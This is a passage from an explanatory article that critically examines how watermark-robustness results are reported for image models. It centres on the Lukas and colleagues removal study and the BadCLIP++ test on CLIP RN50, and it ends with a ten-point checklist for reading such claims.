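A scheme is robust if this value is 0, which means that the owner has at least one setting at which no tested strength removes the watermark and leaves the model usable. This test covers the worst case, in which a thief tries many strengths and keeps the best result. Customers normally fine-tune a model to suit a task, not to remove its watermark, so a scheme that fails this test may still survive most customers' changes.

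The thresholds came from the random-key tests on unmarked models described earlier. On CIFAR-10 they ranged from 5.2% for EWE to 62.3% for one of the adversarial schemes. All of them allow a false positive rate of 5%, which is 500 times as high as 1 in 10,000.

With random labels on CIFAR-10, the study's threshold is 16 matches out of 100, but a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 24. Watermarks the study reports as lost would also fail this stricter test, but some it reports as surviving might fail it too. A copy with 20 matches, for example, passes only the study's test.

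For random labels on ImageNet, the threshold doesn't deliver even the stated 5%. It is 0.66%, so a single match out of 100 is enough to pass. With 1,000 classes, the chance that an unmarked model gets at least one match is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095,$$

or nearly 10%. Lukas and colleagues modelled the scores with a normal distribution, which fits poorly when the expected number of matches is only 0.1. Lukas (2024), in *Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis with a revised account of the study, gives this threshold as 7%. That is probably a decimal-point error, because the same normal calculation gives about 0.6%.

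The graphs also need careful reading. To show all the schemes on one scale, Lukas and colleagues converted each trigger accuracy $x$ to

$$S(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{0.5x + 0.5 - \tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the scheme's threshold. A score of 0.5 is then the pass mark for every scheme, and 1 means that every trigger works. But for random labels on CIFAR-10, a model that matches no triggers at all scores 0.41, and an average unmarked model scores 0.47. A reader who took 0.41 to mean that two fifths of the watermark remained would be wrong.

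### The results for fine-tuning, quantisation and JPEG

The study included clean fine-tuning, weight quantisation and JPEG compression, but neither the preprint nor the thesis gives a separate result for any of them. The most detailed table covers ten other changes. The remaining results appear only in three broad groups: changes to the query images, changes to the model, and new models trained on the marked model's answers.

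When a paper gives only one result for a group of changes, a finding that the watermark survived all of them also supplies the missing result for each change. If the watermark failed, any change in the group could be responsible.

| Change | How Lukas and colleagues tested it | What the group results imply |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | The four protocols of Adi and colleagues, with a third of the training images | EWE survived on ImageNet, and one watermark in the weights survived on both datasets |
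| Weight quantisation | 4 or 5 bits, followed by one epoch of fine-tuning | The same two watermarks survived |
| JPEG compression | Qualities from 5 to 95 | It probably removed no backdoor watermark on ImageNet, but the CIFAR-10 results are unclear |

Changes to the model removed every watermark except EWE on ImageNet. These changes include methods designed to remove watermarks, so most of the failures aren't evidence about a customer's fine-tuning. Only one change removed the watermark that Uchida and colleagues' scheme puts in the weights, and Lukas and colleagues had designed that change specifically against this scheme. Fine-tuning and quantisation alone must therefore have left the watermark readable.

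The fine-tuning images came from the same collection as the original training images. The two protocols that reinitialise the last layer used the marked model's own predictions as labels. These tests therefore don't cover a customer fine-tuning the model for a new task with new classes.

In the quantisation test, Lukas and colleagues also rounded the weights before the extra training, whereas customers usually round them afterwards. Ordinary training moves weights off the 16 or 32 values that rounding allows, so the copies they tested were no longer 4-bit or 5-bit models unless they rounded the weights again.

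Changes to the query images often lowered trigger accuracy without removing the watermark. On CIFAR-10, at least three of the seven backdoor schemes failed after some change to the images. The paper names only blurring and a neural network that compresses and rebuilds each picture, so it is unclear whether JPEG compression had the same effect. The paper says that neither named change removed these watermarks on ImageNet, but its appendix says that the rebuilding network wasn't used on ImageNet.

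Lukas and colleagues say the complete results are available in an interactive online graph. The official code is also public on the dnn-security GitHub page, so an owner who needs a figure for JPEG alone could run that test.

### Single changes and sequences

Every scheme in the study failed against at least one change. No single change removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets, but sequences of changes did.

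The paper contradicts itself about whether any single change removed every watermark on CIFAR-10. According to its conclusion, training a new model on the marked model's answers removed them all. But in its table, the watermark from the scheme with false answers survived this method, and according to the text, only a different method removed it. If the table is right, no single change removed all eleven watermarks on either dataset. The thesis has the same contradiction.

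On ImageNet, the watermarks from the noise triggers and one of the adversarial schemes survived that method, but a sequence of changes removed them. A watermark can pass a single test even if its score has fallen a long way, as long as the score stays above the threshold. Lukas and colleagues found that many changes that failed to remove a watermark still weakened it considerably, which leaves less margin for the next change.

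Tests of single changes therefore don't establish that a watermark will survive a sequence of them. But the successful sequences in this study were deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Neither they nor the group results show that fine-tuning followed by quantisation and JPEG compression would also remove it.

Fine-tuning, quantisation, JPEG compression and cropping, applied alone or together, give 15 possible treatments. A paper that tests each change only on its own leaves out 11 of them, even ignoring differences in strength. An owner is quite likely to meet one of those 11, in which a customer has fine-tuned and quantised the model and the service crops and compresses every upload.

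A tester with little time could start with that full sequence. If the watermark passes comfortably, it will probably pass the shorter sequences too, although one change occasionally makes a trigger easier to recognise after another. If it fails, the tester can run four more tests, each leaving out one change, to see whether one change is responsible or the damage builds up gradually.

### The *BadCLIP++* watermark test

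*BadCLIP++* tests a watermark in CLIP RN50, a public model that turns images and captions into vectors. It marks four versions of the model, with between 1,000 and 5,000 trigger images among about 500,000 training pairs. The test compares each image's vector with the stored average of the trigger vectors and uses the same threshold for every processed copy.

The table gives the true-positive rate (TPR) and, in brackets, the share of triggers the test misses. When nearly every trigger works, differences are easier to see in that share.

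| Share of training data marked | Original | After fine-tuning | After image changes | After 8-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90.31% (9.69%) | 82.31% (17.69%) | 86.23% (13.77%) | 89.54% (10.46%) |
| 0.3% | 98.54% (1.46%) | 97.12% (2.88%) | 98.25% (1.75%) | 98.43% (1.57%) |
| 0.5% | 99.47% (0.53%) | 98.04% (1.96%) | 99.18% (0.82%) | 99.26% (0.74%) |
| 1.0% | 99.95% (0.05%) | 99.88% (0.12%) | 99.93% (0.07%) | 99.95% (0.05%) |

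Marking 0.3% of the training data instead of 0.2% cut the original model's miss rate from 9.69% to 1.46%. Fine-tuning raised the miss rate most at every marking rate, roughly doubling it at 0.2% and 0.3% and nearly quadrupling it at 0.5%. The paper describes the true positive rate at 0.5% as stable above 99%, but it reports 98.04% after fine-tuning.

### What the table establishes

Taken at face value, the table shows that the trigger response remained strong in all four models after each treatment. Several details limit what else a reader can conclude from it.

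Measuring a true positive rate (TPR) requires images that contain the trigger. According to the appendix, however, all the detection images were clean, without markers, and the trigger samples were used only to plant the watermark. Taken literally, this would leave no positive cases. Perhaps the researchers added the trigger to new clean photographs, which would be a sound test. They may instead have reused the trigger samples from training. The vectors of those samples helped to produce the stored average, so the TPR for new trigger samples could be lower. The paper should specify which images were used as positive cases.

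The table and main text identify the fine-tuning treatment as CleanCLIP, a method designed to weaken planted responses in models like this one, but the appendix describes ten epochs of fine-tuning on clean data. Elsewhere, the paper lists CleanCLIP and ordinary fine-tuning as separate treatments, and they had very different effects on some models. The second column may therefore not represent a customer's fine-tuning. The appendix also refers to results for five settings but names only four.

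**What were the image changes?** The appendix groups Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and centre cropping into one setting. It gives no JPEG quality or crop size, and doesn't say whether each image received one change or all three. If each image received all three, 86.23% is a useful result for a sequence. If the figure is an average of three separate tests, it could hide a weakness. Suppose that noise and JPEG had no effect at 0.2%. The TPR after cropping would then be

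$$3 \times 86.23\% - 2 \times 90.31\% = 78.07\%.$$

At 1.0%, the average of 99.93% could hide only a small drop under cropping. Even if every trigger survived noise and JPEG compression, at least 99.79% must have survived cropping.

**How severe was the quantisation?** The test quantised the model only to 8 bits, which rarely harms a watermark. MPAI, which develops standards for AI-based data coding, lists quantisation tests for neural network watermarks that range from 32 bits down to 2 and cover anything from one layer to all of them. A result of 89.54% at 8 bits doesn't show how the same model would respond at 4.

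MPAI also suggests fine-tuning for up to half the original number of epochs. This helps make tests comparable if the learning rate and optimiser are stated too.

Keeping the threshold fixed was reasonable, but the paper reports no new false-positive rate for the processed copies or images, so 1 in 10,000 is only the intended rate for the last three columns. Its description of the test also doesn't give the size of the calibration set. Even for the original model, an owner would need about 30,000 independent clean images to support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

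The kind of clean images used for calibration may matter as much as how many there are. Training ties the trigger to the category "banana", so clean photographs of bananas are probably the most likely to cause false alarms. If one calibration image in 1,000 shows a banana, the test could flag one banana photograph in 10 and still have an overall FPR of 1 in 10,000. On a grocer's website, where bananas are more common, the FPR would be far higher than the calibration set suggests.

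**How precise are the figures?** The description of the test doesn't give confidence intervals or the number of test images, and it mentions no repeat runs. If the test used 10,000 trigger images, the last row would mean 5, 12, 7 and 5 misses, and differences that small could be due to chance. In the first row, misses would rise from 969 to 1,769 after fine-tuning, which is far too large an increase to be explained by which images happened to be chosen. But each row may describe a single marked model, so neither comparison shows how much the results would vary if someone planted the watermark again.

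A drop in TPR from 90% to 82% hardly matters when the watermark is used to identify a copied model. Suppose an owner sends ten new trigger images to the fine-tuned copy and requires at least two hits to claim ownership. If each image independently has an 82.31% chance of a hit, the owner would miss the copy about once in 700,000 checks.

False accusations are the larger concern, because the paper's description of the watermark test includes no unmarked encoders. The original public CLIP RN50 would be an especially useful comparison, since competitors may have started from it too. Without such a comparison, the table shows that the marked encoder responds to its triggers, but not that the test can distinguish a copy from a model that wasn't copied.

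**Would the watermark survive all the changes together?** The table allows only a guess. At 0.2%, fine-tuning kept 91.1% of the original detections, the image changes kept 95.5% and quantisation kept 99.1%. If these effects were independent, the TPR after all three would be

$$90.31\% \times 0.911 \times 0.955 \times 0.991 \approx 78\%.$$

At 1.0%, the same calculation gives about 99.9%. A real copy could do worse if fine-tuning leaves many trigger scores just above the threshold, where a little compression or rounding would push them below it.

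The February 2026 preprint appears to be the only version of the paper so far, so these questions remain open. The 1.0% model is promising enough to test more fully, with new triggers, unmarked encoders and 4-bit copies, and with JPEG and cropping results reported separately.

### A checklist for reading robustness claims

1. **Cases:** Are the positives and negatives images or models? Were the test triggers new?
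2. **Threshold:** What false-positive rate did the researchers choose, how many independent cases support it, and did they measure it again after processing?
3. **Unmarked models:** How many did they test, did these include any public model that the owner started from, and did they process them in the same way?
4. **Treatment:** Could someone repeat it from the description, including the learning rate, quantisation method, JPEG quality, and crop size?
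5. **Usefulness:** How accurate was the processed copy at its ordinary task? An average can hide the loss of one class. Lukas and colleagues found that planting some watermarks could make a model forget a whole class, which lowers overall accuracy on ImageNet by only about 0.1%.
6. **Separate results:** Does each change have its own figure at each strength?
7. **Sequences:** Did the researchers also apply the changes together, in the order that a customer would?
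8. **Repeats:** How many times did they plant the watermark again with new triggers, and how much did the results vary?
9. **Scope:** Did they test more than one dataset? Lukas and colleagues found that surviving on CIFAR-10 didn't guarantee surviving on ImageNet, or the reverse.
10. **Consistency:** Do the text, tables and appendix describe the same experiment?
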